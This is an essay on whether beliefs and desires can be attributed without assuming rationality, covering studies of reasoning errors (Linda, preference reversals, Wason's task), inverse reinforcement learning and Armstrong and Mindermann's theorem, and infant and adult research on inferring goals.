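*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) repeated a later version of the Linda problem with 1,032 people. Each person estimated how many of 100 people like Linda would fit one description. The average estimate was 10 for bank tellers and 19 for bank tellers and feminists. The researchers also tried the wording "bank tellers and are feminists", in case people were taking "and" to mean "or", and the average was 20.

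The mistake didn't appear with James, a college dropout from a bohemian family. People estimated that 18 in 100 people like him were Republicans and that 15 were Republicans and artists, which is consistent. So the Linda effect is real, but people don't necessarily make the same mistake about everyone.

These numbers also count against the simple explanation, which Stich attributes to Tversky and Kahneman, that people average the two likelihoods. The estimate for feminists like Linda was 58, so averaging it with the 10 for bank tellers would give 34 instead of 19. For James, it would give 27 instead of 15.

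### Choosing one bet and paying more for the other

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets like this one:

- The safer bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. Its average payout is 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95.
- The riskier bet: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Its average payout is 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94.

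In their main experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair and later gave the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of these, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. Students rarely put a higher price on the safer bet after choosing the riskier one.

Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people use different methods to price a bet and to choose between bets. To set a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. When they choose, they have no such starting point, so the chance of winning matters more.

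They then ran the experiment with real payouts and 14 carefully trained students, and 11 of them still reversed at least once. In interviews, the experimenter tried to talk these students out of it. Six changed their answers after a little persuasion, and three did so only when he explained how he could keep taking their points by selling them the riskier bet at their own price, swapping it for the safer one and buying that back for less. The other two refused to change anything.

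Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether people could have stable preferences and simply make random mistakes. In their model, a share *p* of people really prefer the safer bet, and everyone is equally likely to make a mistake. To fit the main experiment, p(1 − p) would have to be 0.295, but it can't be more than 0.25.

O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, used a model that allows for more noise in people's answers. Suppose someone slightly prefers the safer bet and chooses it nine times in ten, but finds pricing harder and puts the higher price on it only six times in ten. A hundred people like that would seem much more cautious when choosing than when pricing, though none of their preferences had changed. O'Donoghue and colleagues reanalysed 323 earlier experiments and 424 newer ones, and found that 80% to 90% were compatible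 with stable preferences.

That test isn't very sensitive. The newer experiments recorded both choices and valuations by the same people, which allowed a stricter test. Assuming that preferences and errors follow bell curves, O'Donoghue and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that preferences are stable in about 80% of 84 data sets. People were more cautious when choosing in about half the sets and more cautious when valuing in the other half. Preferences seem to depend on how you ask about them, though not always in the way Lichtenstein and Slovic found.

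This makes it hard to say which bet a student really prefers, but the student's other desires are just as clear as before. All the students wanted to win more and lose less, since otherwise they would hardly have minded the experimenter's trick.

### Stich's conclusion

Stich used Wason's results against Dennett. People in Wason's experiments understand the question, choose the wrong cards and argue for their choice, so they plainly believe it is right. But if only a rational creature could have beliefs, nobody could reason irrationally, because anyone who did would have no beliefs to reason with.

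Even if people take the rule to mean that a card has a D *if and only if* it has a 3, "D and 3" is the wrong answer. Any of the four cards could break that rule, so they should turn over all four.

Stich's argument therefore counts against the claim that belief requires perfect rationality, but it doesn't show that people could have beliefs without being rational at all. Stich himself thought that mistakes as baffling as Otto's make it hard to say what someone believes.

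### Cohen's reply

The opposite conclusion comes from Cohen, in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, which first appeared in 1981. As Stich sets it out, the argument has four steps:

1. We find out how people *ought* to reason by collecting their intuitions about particular inferences and looking for the simplest principles that fit most of them.
2. Psychologists find out what people are basically *able* to do, their competence, by fitting principles to the same intuitions in the same way.
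3. So both theories will contain the same principles, and normal people's competence is rational.
4. When people reason badly, something has interfered with that competence, such as inattention or a limited memory.

Cohen's model was the linguist's account of grammar. Speakers make slips of the tongue, but nobody concludes that they have mastered the wrong grammar.

The mistakes are regular, which is an obvious objection to calling them slips. In the abstract row of Ragni and colleagues' figures, three-quarters of people made one of the same two selections. Cohen's answer is that grammatical mistakes can be regular too. Nearly everyone stumbles over "The horse raced past the barn fell", a correct sentence about a horse that somebody raced past a barn. His account also fits quite well with the nine gamblers who changed their answers and the decision scientists who misjudged Linda, since the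 scientists had studied the rule they broke. The two gamblers who refused to change their answers, and the people who kept defending their choice of Wason's cards, fit it less well.

Stich's main objection is to the first step. French and Korean speakers have different linguistic competences, and he saw no reason why competence in reasoning shouldn't also vary. If it does, Cohen's method will give several sets of principles and no way to tell which is correct. Cohen could say that everyone's principles are right for them, but then some stupid inferences would be right for the people who make them. He could choose the majority's principles, but most people may ignore regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

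Stich and Richard Nisbett proposed that when we criticise someone's reasoning, we compare it with the principles that experts accept after reflection. This explains why someone who has just learned about regression to the mean will distrust their intuition. Their proposal leaves open what makes somebody an expert, but it allows for most people to be wrong.

Even if Cohen is right, his argument does little to support Dennett's view. A competence that people often fail to use is a poor basis for predicting what they will do. And discovering that normal human beings have this competence wouldn't show that every believer must have it.

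### Stopping before the right answer

Some apparent mistakes may be the best that anyone could do with limited time and memory. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed this idea in *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020). They proposed that psychologists should look for the way of thinking that gives the highest value of

expected benefit of the result − expected cost of the thinking.

Lichtenstein and Slovic, borrowing from Tversky, had made a similar suggestion about their gamblers. Rough methods might save a lot of effort and usually lead to results not much worse than the best ones, as long as nobody sets out to exploit them.

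Suppose you are pricing the riskier bet, which is worth about $4. You start from the $16 you could win, and each adjustment halves your error. Each dollar of remaining error costs you 10 cents on average, because you will seldom have to act on your price, and each adjustment takes effort worth 20 cents.

| Adjustments | Price | Cost of error | Cost of effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $16.00 | 120¢ | 0¢ | 120¢ |
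| 1 | $10.00 | 60¢ | 20¢ | 80¢ |
| 2 | $7.00 | 30¢ | 40¢ | 70¢ |
| 3 | $5.50 | 15¢ | 60¢ | 75¢ |
| 4 | $4.75 | 7.5¢ | 80¢ | 87.5¢ |

It is best to stop after two adjustments, at a price of $7. If working out the exact answer took a dollar's worth of effort, doing so would leave you 30 cents worse off than stopping there. For the safer bet, you would start from $4 and keep that price, since it is already about right. So you would price the riskier bet $3 higher, even if you would choose the safer one.

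This makes the reversal look sensible, but you couldn't have used the table yourself. You would need the right price to fill it in, and if you knew that, you wouldn't have to adjust anything. But you can have a habit of stopping after a couple of adjustments, which you acquired because it usually works. The habit may be rational in the sense that it is good to have, even though the price it gives you this time is wrong.

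Resource rationality therefore moves the assumption of rationality from a person's behaviour to the design behind it. You can't predict the $7 price just from what a sensible person would charge, because it also depends on how people work, namely where they start, how far each adjustment moves them and how much effort it takes. The design may be good overall and still fail in some situations. Stich mentions a toad that learns to avoid a nasty-tasting millipede after one try, but keeps eating lead shot rolled past it until it is too full to jump.

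The approach also has trouble with people who keep making a mistake when correcting it would be easy. The trained students in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment kept making theirs even though they priced every bet three times, for real money, and the experimenter urged them to reconsider. Saying that thinking still took too much effort for them explains nothing if the mistake is the only evidence that it did.

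### Beliefs that resist evidence

Some beliefs seem to survive because people don't want to lose them. In an experiment that Stich describes, people tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The experimenters told some of them that they were doing very well and others that they were doing badly, regardless of their answers. The experimenters then explained the deception and even showed each person the instruction sheet that had assigned them to succeed or fail. Those who had been told they were doing well still rated their ability much higher than those who had been told they were doing badly.

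In *Troubles with Bayesianism* (2019), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argued that people have a "psychological immune system" that protects the beliefs most important to their sense of who they are. When evidence threatens one of these beliefs, they feel discomfort and relieve it however they can, sometimes by holding the belief more strongly. In a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson, young Christians read a fake article that said the resurrection was a hoax. Those who accepted the article as true became more committed to their faith.

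If Mandelbaum is right, some beliefs change according to laws that aren't rational, and a predictor could use those laws without asking what the believer ought to conclude. But the evidence for them is mixed. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections of false political claims on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people, and reported in 2019 that none of the corrections made people believe the false claim more strongly. In 2024, 39 laboratories published a joint replication of a classic experiment on cognitive dissonance, in which people write an essay against their own opinion. The essays did shift people's opinions. According to the usual theory, the shift should depend on whether people felt free to refuse, but the laboratories found that this made no difference.

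Psychologists also disagree about how much of the resistance is irrational. If you are confident that something is true and a newspaper denies it, you may have good reason to trust the newspaper less. This defence works less well for Batson's believers, who had accepted the article. The people who sorted suicide notes may have found their own explanations for why they were good at it, such as having a friend who was depressed, and the debriefing gave them no reason to doubt those explanations.

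People must do some reasoning even on the strongest version of Mandelbaum's theory. The article about the resurrection could upset readers and make them defensive only if they saw that it conflicted with Christianity.

### What it takes to describe a mistake

The same is true of the other experiments. To say that people chose the wrong cards, we have to assume they understood the rule and knew the cards had hidden sides. The people who defended their choice could even see that the card they had left out broke the rule. Anyone who misjudges Linda must have recognised that her past makes her likely to be a feminist. As with delusions, we can recognise these mistakes only because so much else in people's thinking makes sense.

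This supports the identification claim rather than the constitutive one, and the necessary background may be quite small.

The experiments are also poorly suited to finding someone with beliefs and no rationality. Psychologists usually plan to discard answers from people who didn't understand the question or take it seriously. Chandrashekar and colleagues found four such people, though including them made no difference to the results. If somebody's answers had no sensible connection with the questions, a psychologist would probably attribute them to confusion or boredom rather than report a discovery about belief. The experiments therefore show that people aren't perfectly rational. But they could hardly have refuted Cherniak's minimal requirement, so their failure to refute it is little evidence that it is true.

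## Whether beliefs and desires can be inferred from behaviour without assuming rationality

The psychologists who tested people with cards and bets could give them instructions, ask for their reasons and pay them for winning. Someone who could only watch would have much less evidence and, according to the identification claim, would have to assume some rationality. Economists and AI researchers have studied a mathematical version of this problem because they want to infer people's preferences from their behaviour.

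### One choice, many explanations

A man who leaves his umbrella at home may believe that the day will be dry and want to stay dry, or he may believe that it will rain and want to get wet. His behaviour is rational under either explanation, so you can't tell which is right just by assuming that he is rational.

Less eccentric desires raise the same problem. On the earlier values, carrying the umbrella is worth 5, staying dry without it 10 and getting wet 0, so he should leave it behind only if he thinks the chance of rain is below a half. But if he minds getting wet less, and it is worth 4, he should leave the umbrella behind at any chance below five in six. His choice therefore rules out some combinations of belief and desire but doesn't determine either one.

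Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show the size of the problem by counting. Suppose someone can be in 10 situations and has three possible actions in each. Twenty probabilities describe her behaviour completely, two for each situation, since the third follows from the other two. Describing her desires and beliefs takes about 300 numbers, 30 for how much she values each action in each situation and 270 for where she thinks each action will lead.

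Economists usually add an assumption called rational expectations, that people's beliefs about the odds match the real odds. This is like Dennett's rule that agents believe what they ought to, and it means economists have to infer only the desires. They can also assume the desires and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study that assumed professional tennis servers want only to win the game, and used this to infer their beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects their chances. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) shows that an observer can in principle infer even mistaken beliefs, if people weigh the benefits of paying attention against the effort.

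AI researchers call their version of the problem *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer gives a machine a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the machine learns to collect as much reward as it can. The inverse problem is to infer the reward function from the behaviour.

Even when an agent is perfectly rational and its beliefs are known, its behaviour doesn't fully determine its desires. Suppose you add 3 to the value a commuter places on walking to the station, and subtract 3 from the value of everything she can do once she gets there. If she doesn't discount later rewards, her journeys are worth as much as before, so she will make the same choices. But if the road stopped leading to the station, someone who really valued the walk more might still take it. Rawat and Rust report that watching an agent in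 two sufficiently different environments removes this ambiguity.

### Choices with some noise in them

People don't always choose the same thing in the same circumstances. Researchers often allow for this with a noisy-choice model, in which the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(U(A) − U(B)))).

Here U is how much the agent values each option, and b measures how reliably the agent picks the better one. If b is 0, the agent chooses at random, and if b is very large, the agent almost always picks the better option. Now suppose you see someone choose A 73% of the time. At least three descriptions fit:

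| b | U(A) − U(B) | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 73% |
| −1 | −1 | 73% |

The difference between the first two rows may only be a matter of units, like measuring a distance in miles or kilometres, but it becomes important when b varies from one choice to another. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, considers people who compare pairs of chatbot answers. If they choose each answer about half the time, they may think the answers are equally good, or one answer may be much worse in a way that few of them notice. Their choices can't distinguish these cases because they reveal only b multiplied by the difference in value.

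A difference in units can't explain the last row, where the agent values B more and still picks A about three times in four. Observing more choices wouldn't distinguish this agent from one that tends to pick what it values more. If someone chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the model with b = 1 predicts that they will choose A over C 88% of the time, and so does the model with b = −1 and the values reversed.

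An observer could still discover that both versions are wrong. Xing analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots in pairs, and found that no set of scores with a constant b fitted them. But votes that refute both versions don't show whether people pick what they value more or what they value less. To rule out the last row, you have to assume that b is positive, which is a very weak assumption of rationality.

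### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general result. They divided an agent into a reward function R, which represents what the agent wants, and a *planner* p, which turns those wants into behaviour. All the agent's good sense, biases and mistakes belong to the planner. A *policy* π is a complete list of what the agent does in every situation. A planner and a reward function together explain the policy if

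p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise, so watching the agent for longer can't help.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy π and any reward function, there is a planner that produces π from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because you can always choose a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs π. For example, a woman who takes the early train, which usually has free seats, might want above all to stand the whole way to work, but have a planner that puts her on the early train whatever she wants.

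Nobody would take that planner seriously, and the obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation, a rule known as Occam's razor. Richard Dub relied on something like it to choose between interpretations. But Armstrong and Mindermann showed that several absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- She wants nothing at all, and her planner just produces her behaviour.
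- In every situation she wants to do exactly what she does, and she always does what she wants most.
- In every situation she wants to do anything except what she does, and she always does what she wants least.

They measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for the woman's policy has a million characters, and the code to run a planner on a reward function adds perhaps a hundred. Then no explanation that produces her policy can be much shorter than a million characters, because adding that code to it would give a shorter program for her policy. Each absurd explanation consists of the program for her policy and perhaps another hundred characters, so it is close to the minimum. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation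 takes one character.

Every explanation also has a counterpart that is about as simple and predicts the same behaviour. The counterpart reverses both the reward function and the planner, so that the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward function it receives, and the two reversals cancel. The behaviour of the robot with a misplaced minus sign in its steering code can be explained in both ways.

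Armstrong and Mindermann gave reasons to expect the sensible explanation to be *more* complex than the absurd ones, though they didn't prove it. A sensible explanation has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. For instance, seeing an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, and the effect seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is irrational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. These reasons are plausible, but the theorem about twins already shows that you can't use simplicity to determine whether someone wants a thing or its opposite.

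Absurd explanations of her behaviour can use the same efficient summary as a sensible account of her desires, so efficiency doesn't favour the sensible one. "She wants a seat" covers hundreds of mornings, and the shortest program for her policy may store a high value for getting a seat and use it to choose trains. Someone who says that she wants nothing can count all of this as part of her planner. The disagreement is then mostly about labels, and Sloman would call the stored value desire-like whichever label it had.

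The theorem is also a problem for the view that assuming rationality is enough to pick out the right explanation of behaviour. Any behaviour is perfectly rational if the agent wants to do exactly what she does in every situation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes a similar point about the noisy-choice model, which can fit any policy that gives every action some chance, although the reward function it finds may not be the agent's own. Dennett avoided this problem by also assuming that agents want things like food, comfort and survival.

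### Building in particular biases

Another way to narrow the possibilities is to allow only planners with known human failings. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that allows for false beliefs and *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to overvalue whatever is available now. In a simple version, a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + d) of its full value. Someone who discounts this way prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 feels like $55. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because these feel like $3.44 and $3.23. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100.

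In one example, a woman looking for lunch goes to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. If you just count her choices, she seems to prefer doughnuts. But she took a longer route to the café, which makes sense if she was avoiding a doughnut shop she knew would tempt her. The program put the probability that she prefers the café at 59%. Of 50 people who saw the same choices, 54% agreed, which is too close to half to be much support.

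The woman's walk still fits more than one combination of belief and desire. The longer route also passes a noodle shop, which is closed. If she thought it was open, she may have set out for noodles and settled for the café. If she knew it was closed, her walk is no evidence of how much she likes noodles.

This approach works only if the program allows for the right biases. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because he underestimated the work. A program that allowed only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that he enjoys writing all night. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, cite proofs that a wrong model of someone's behaviour almost always leads to a wrong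 reward function, and that in some settings a tiny error in the model can cause an enormous error in the inferred reward function.

But the right model needn't be a rational one. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie beyond a dangerous hole, one on each side. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her behaviour doesn't reveal her preference. An optimist reveals hers by taking the risk and heading for the reward she likes more. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) likewise shows that someone who learns to choose well may reveal only which option is best, while someone who keeps making noisy choices also reveals how much better it is, because she makes more mistakes when the difference is small.

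Economists have found a similar result for gambles. If everyone in a group follows expected utility theory, an observer can infer from their choices exactly how preferences vary within the group. Without that assumption, the observer generally can't. But *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) proves that the inference also works if everyone is averse to disappointment, giving extra weight to results worse than they hoped for. So an observer can still identify what people want by assuming a specific departure from expected utility theory.

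### Learning the biases from examples

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid choosing the biases in advance. They simulated agents moving around grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or easily tempted, and half of them also chose noisily. A program then tried to learn how each agent planned, on the assumption that it planned in the same way on every grid. The researchers scored the program by how much of the available reward you would collect if you planned perfectly using the rewards it had inferred:

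| What the program assumed or knew | Average score |
|---|---|
| The agent plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| The agent chooses noisily | 79.7% |
| The agent is close to perfect, with adjustments to fit its behaviour | 86.4% |
| The agent's real rewards on 7,000 of 8,000 grids | 89.5% |
| Neither near-perfect planning nor any real rewards | 2.6% |

The program with neither kind of help was very bad at working out what the agents wanted but very good at predicting what they would do. When an agent planned perfectly, this version predicted 72% of its moves on new grids, while no other version got above 64%. This is a small-scale example of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the program found a combination of planner and rewards that fitted the behaviour even though the rewards were wrong.

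Learning the planner could also lower the score. When an agent planned perfectly, a program with an exact model of perfect planning scored 98%, while the one that knew most of the rewards scored 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using a learned planner outweighed the benefit, at least with the methods available in 2019.

Schwarzer and colleagues avoided that problem by leaving out the planner. They trained a program on many examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it, and it learned to infer the rewards directly from the behaviour. It scored close to the maximum on the grids. In simulated tasks with a robot arm, it recovered the rewards as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, however badly the demonstrator performed. The method doesn't require assuming that anyone is rational, but it does require examples where the rewards are already known, and it works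 only for agents that behave like the ones in those examples.

In the simulations, the researchers knew the rewards because they had written them into the agents. Without this knowledge of the design, they couldn't have known that a score of 2.6% was bad, because the program's explanation fitted the behaviour so well. With human beings, they could offer money for reaching certain squares, but they would then have to assume that people want the money.

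### Asking questions and running tests

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies even when an observer asks people what they want, which is usually the easiest way to find out. Speech is a kind of behaviour, and a planner could lead someone to say the opposite of what she wants. The observer also has to know what her words mean, which is the problem Davidson's radical interpreter starts with.

What people say can help us infer their beliefs and desires even if it is inaccurate. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) considers surveys that ask people how likely they would be to make certain choices, and compares their answers with their actual choices. The method allows for biased answers, but it assumes that the same hidden traits influence both the answers and the choices, and that the answers contain enough information about those traits. These assumptions are about what causes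 people's answers, and they don't require people to be rational or honest.

An observer can also intervene instead of only watching. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied players who learn which of several gambling machines pays best. Suppose two machines pay out 60% and 40% of the time, but a player fails to notice half his wins. To him they seem to pay 30% and 20%, so he behaves exactly like an attentive player whose machines really pay that often. Someone who sees only which machine each player chooses can never tell the two apart.

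A test can provably detect confirmation bias. The observer makes the player's favourite machine lose many times in a row. An unbiased player gives up on it, while one who explains away his losses keeps playing. The test doesn't help with a player who fails to notice half of his wins, because he sees a run of losses as anyone else does.

### Looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice can call or fold. She has a full house, and Bob can beat her only with four tens, which is unlikely, although he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out the odds from the cards. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. Both explanations fit the same call, though they attribute opposite desires to her.

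Suppose we could read Alice's program. It might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if the chance is above a half, or it might estimate the chance from Bob's manner and call if it is *below* a half. Armstrong and Mindermann thought that we could tell from the code which program Alice was running, as long as its labels meant what they seemed to mean.

An engineer could check some of the labels by finding out what changes each number. If a number rises with the strength of Alice's cards, labelling it her estimated chance of *losing* would imply that she is wrong in almost every hand. To reject that label, the engineer has to assume that the number is roughly accurate, as with the delivery robot's map, but doesn't have to assume that Alice reasons well.

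Alice's desire is harder to check. A few lines of code that call with good cards could belong to someone who wants to win, or to someone who wants to lose and has a misplaced minus sign, so the engineer needs to see more of the program. If the goal of losing guided how Alice chose her opponents and planned later hands, and only the decision to call had the wrong sign, the engineer could say that she wanted to lose and had a bug. But if every part of the program used this goal to try to win, the engineer would have no reason to call it a goal of losing.

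As with the delivery robot, Davidson's followers can point to the sensible connections that the engineer relies on. But she finds Alice's goal by tracing causes rather than by assuming that Alice is rational, and she can find it even if it leads to the wrong action every time Alice plays.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the extra assumptions "normative" and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that you can't derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is fair for someone who has only a record of behaviour. But you can also observe how Alice's program works. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) starts from the idea that if you know what people do and exactly how they depart from rationality, you can deduce what they want. This can't be true of every agent, since a planner that ignores desires reveals nothing about them, but it is a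 reasonable hope for agents whose desires affect what they do.

Behaviour alone therefore isn't enough, as the identification claim says, but the missing assumption doesn't have to be rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share some assumptions beyond simplicity. They may assume that other people are rational or, like Stich's interpreter, that other people are much like themselves. The second assumption would also rule out most of the absurd explanations, because few of us find that we regularly choose what we like least.

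## What people assume when they attribute beliefs and desires

Psychologists have tested versions of the psychological claim, that people assume others are rational, starting with babies too young to talk.

### A circle that jumps for no reason

*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues, 1995) reports an experiment in which babies watched an animation until they lost interest. In it, a small circle jumps over a rectangle and touches a larger circle. The researchers then removed the rectangle and showed the babies the small circle either making the same jump or going straight to the large circle.

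Babies tend to look longer at what they don't expect. If they had only learned how the circle moved, they should have looked longer at the straight path, which was new to them. Instead they looked longer at the jump, which they had already seen many times but which no longer had a purpose. Other babies had first watched the circle jump while the rectangle stood behind it, so the jump was pointless from the start. These babies didn't look longer at the jump in the test. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) reports the same results for nine-month-olds.

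The title of the 1995 paper credits babies with Dennett's intentional stance, but two of the researchers soon argued for something simpler. In *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, Csibra and Gergely (1998) gave two answers to why the chicken crossed the road: "To get to the other side" and "It wanted to be on the other side." Only the second mentions a mental state. They proposed that babies think in the first way, considering the action, its result and the obstacles, and expecting the most efficient action available. A baby doesn't have to consider what the circle believes, because she can see where the rectangle is.

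Explaining an action as an efficient way to reach a goal works until someone acts on a false belief. A man who looks for his keys in an empty drawer is searching inefficiently. But his search would be efficient if the keys were there, and a child can make sense of it by supposing that he thinks they are. On this account, children start attributing beliefs and desires so that they can keep treating people as rational. Gergely and Csibra argued in *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003) that babies use the same principle that later guides inferences about mental states.

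If they are right, the psychological claim has a good deal of support. But Csibra and Gergely admitted they couldn't show that babies *don't* attribute desires to the circle. They suggested testing autistic children, who often have trouble attributing mental states. If that ability is separate from expecting efficient action, these children should still expect efficient action.

The babies who saw pointless jumps may instead have learned that this circle jumps whether or not it needs to, and so found neither path surprising. In that case, even babies can adjust to an inefficient agent. Taking the shortest path is also a very small part of rationality, and a baby who expects that of an agent needn't expect the agent to be consistent or to reason well.

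### Working backwards from a plan

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the idea into a mathematical model of how adults infer goals. The observer knows roughly how a sensible agent would plan a route to each possible goal, and works backwards from the route to the goal:

P(goal given path) is proportional to P(path given goal) × P(goal).

In one of their mazes, an alien's fastest route to goal B went through a gap in a wall, while its best route to goal A went round the end of the wall. If aliens heading for A go round 60% of the time, aliens heading for B go round only 30% of the time, and the two goals were equally likely beforehand, then an alien that goes round is twice as likely to be heading for A as for B. These percentages are invented, but people in the experiment rated A nearly twice as likely as B after seeing the alien go round.

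The researchers used a noisy-choice model, so their aliens usually took the better step but sometimes didn't. They compared four versions with people's average judgements in three experiments. In the first, people judged an alien's goal as it moved. In the second, they saw a longer path and judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, they watched an alien make several journeys and predicted its route from a new starting place. These are the correlations, where 1 would be a perfect match:

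| What the model assumed | Goal now | Goal earlier | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| The goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| The alien may stop somewhere on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The alien wants whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last version is a crude rule that ignores most of the path. It did nearly as well as the best model in the first experiment, but later experiments distinguish them more clearly.

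The version with one fixed goal has to treat every detour as a mistake, and it did worst. People seem to have assumed that the alien had changed its mind or had an errand to run. This fits Dennett's observation that when a prediction fails, we revise what we think the agent wants before we question whether it is rational. But people also seem to have expected more random mistakes in the second experiment, where the instructions said scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go. Baker and colleagues point out that the task was also harder, which could have made people less sure of their answers.

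Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues added beliefs in a later model, described in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017). They showed people a scene in which a student looks for lunch from a food truck. He can see a Korean truck from his office, but he walks past it to look behind a building. He finds a Lebanese truck there, turns round and goes back to the Korean one. People concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find a Mexican truck there, although none appeared in the scene.

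Across 73 such scenes, the model's correlation with people's average ratings was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. When the researchers removed the assumption that walking takes effort, the correlations fell to 0.75 for desires and 0.10 for beliefs. In this model, the student's detour is evidence of his beliefs only because he wouldn't have walked that far without a reason. A formula based on the direction of his movements, which the researchers had fitted to people's ratings, did almost as well for beliefs, at 0.77, but much worse for desires.

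The researchers had produced 78 scenes, but they left five out of the analysis because no rational agent would have behaved as the agents in them did. Their results are therefore good evidence that people find the sensible explanation of behaviour when there is one. To learn whether people *need* a sensible explanation before they attribute beliefs and desires, we would want to know how they interpreted the five excluded scenes.

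Baker and colleagues offer a different argument for the psychological claim. They think demonstrations of human irrationality are so striking because we intuitively expect people to be rational, even where they aren't. This may explain why the Linda experiment became famous. But people aren't usually surprised when a child gives the wrong change. And many people who hear about Wason's cards choose the wrong ones themselves, so they are surprised by the right answer rather than by other people's choices.

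### Expecting other people to be biased

People also expect particular kinds of irrationality. In 2002 the psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross reported that people considered the average American more prone than themselves to a range of biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. When someone says that a colleague has convinced himself the project failed because of bad luck, they are attributing both a belief and an irrational way of arriving at it.

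Daniel Hawthorne-Madell and Noah Goodman tested whether people expect wishful thinking in others. In expected utility theory, how much you want something to happen has no effect on how likely you think it is. But their participants thought that other people would judge an event more likely if they wanted it to happen. The participants' own estimates in the same task showed no such bias, so they seem to have overestimated other people's irrationality.

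These findings rule out the psychological claim if it means that people expect no systematic errors from one another. They are consistent with a weaker version, in which people expect sensible behaviour by default but make exceptions for failings they know about. This version would resemble Newell's mixed models, in which we allow for forgetting and haste.

### Using your own mind

The philosopher Alvin Goldman defended an alternative called simulation theory. In this view, you imagine having the other person's beliefs and desires and see what you would decide, much as Newell's observer does, so you don't need a theory of how rational people behave.

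Simulation and an assumption of rationality lead to different predictions when the observer makes the same mistakes as the people observed. Someone who would mistakenly turn over the D and the 3 in Wason's task will expect other people to do the same, and will be right more often than someone who expects them to reason correctly. If people simulate one another, they can predict errors without recognizing them as errors.

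Baker and colleagues accepted that their results fit either account. Their observers may have had a theory that agents plan efficiently, or they may have used their own ability to plan, which is fairly efficient in a simple maze. The researchers proposed to compare the two accounts by measuring how each observer plans. For example, someone who tends to overlook gaps in walls should be slower to conclude that an alien that went round the wall wasn't heading for B. An observer whose judgements follow her own habits in this way is probably simulating, while one who judges the alien by the shortest route, even though she would have missed it herself, is probably relying on a theory.

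The study of wishful thinking is a problem for simulation theory, because the participants expected a bias that their own minds didn't produce. A defender could say that the participants simulated first and then adjusted the result, using what they had heard about other people. This is plausible, but it would mean that people have some general beliefs about how minds go wrong, which is part of what simulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

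### The robot vacuum cleaner

Researchers who study how people think about robots often say they are measuring the intentional stance. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, argues that they measure only half of it, because they ask whether people attribute mental states to a robot but not whether people expect the robot to act rationally on those states.

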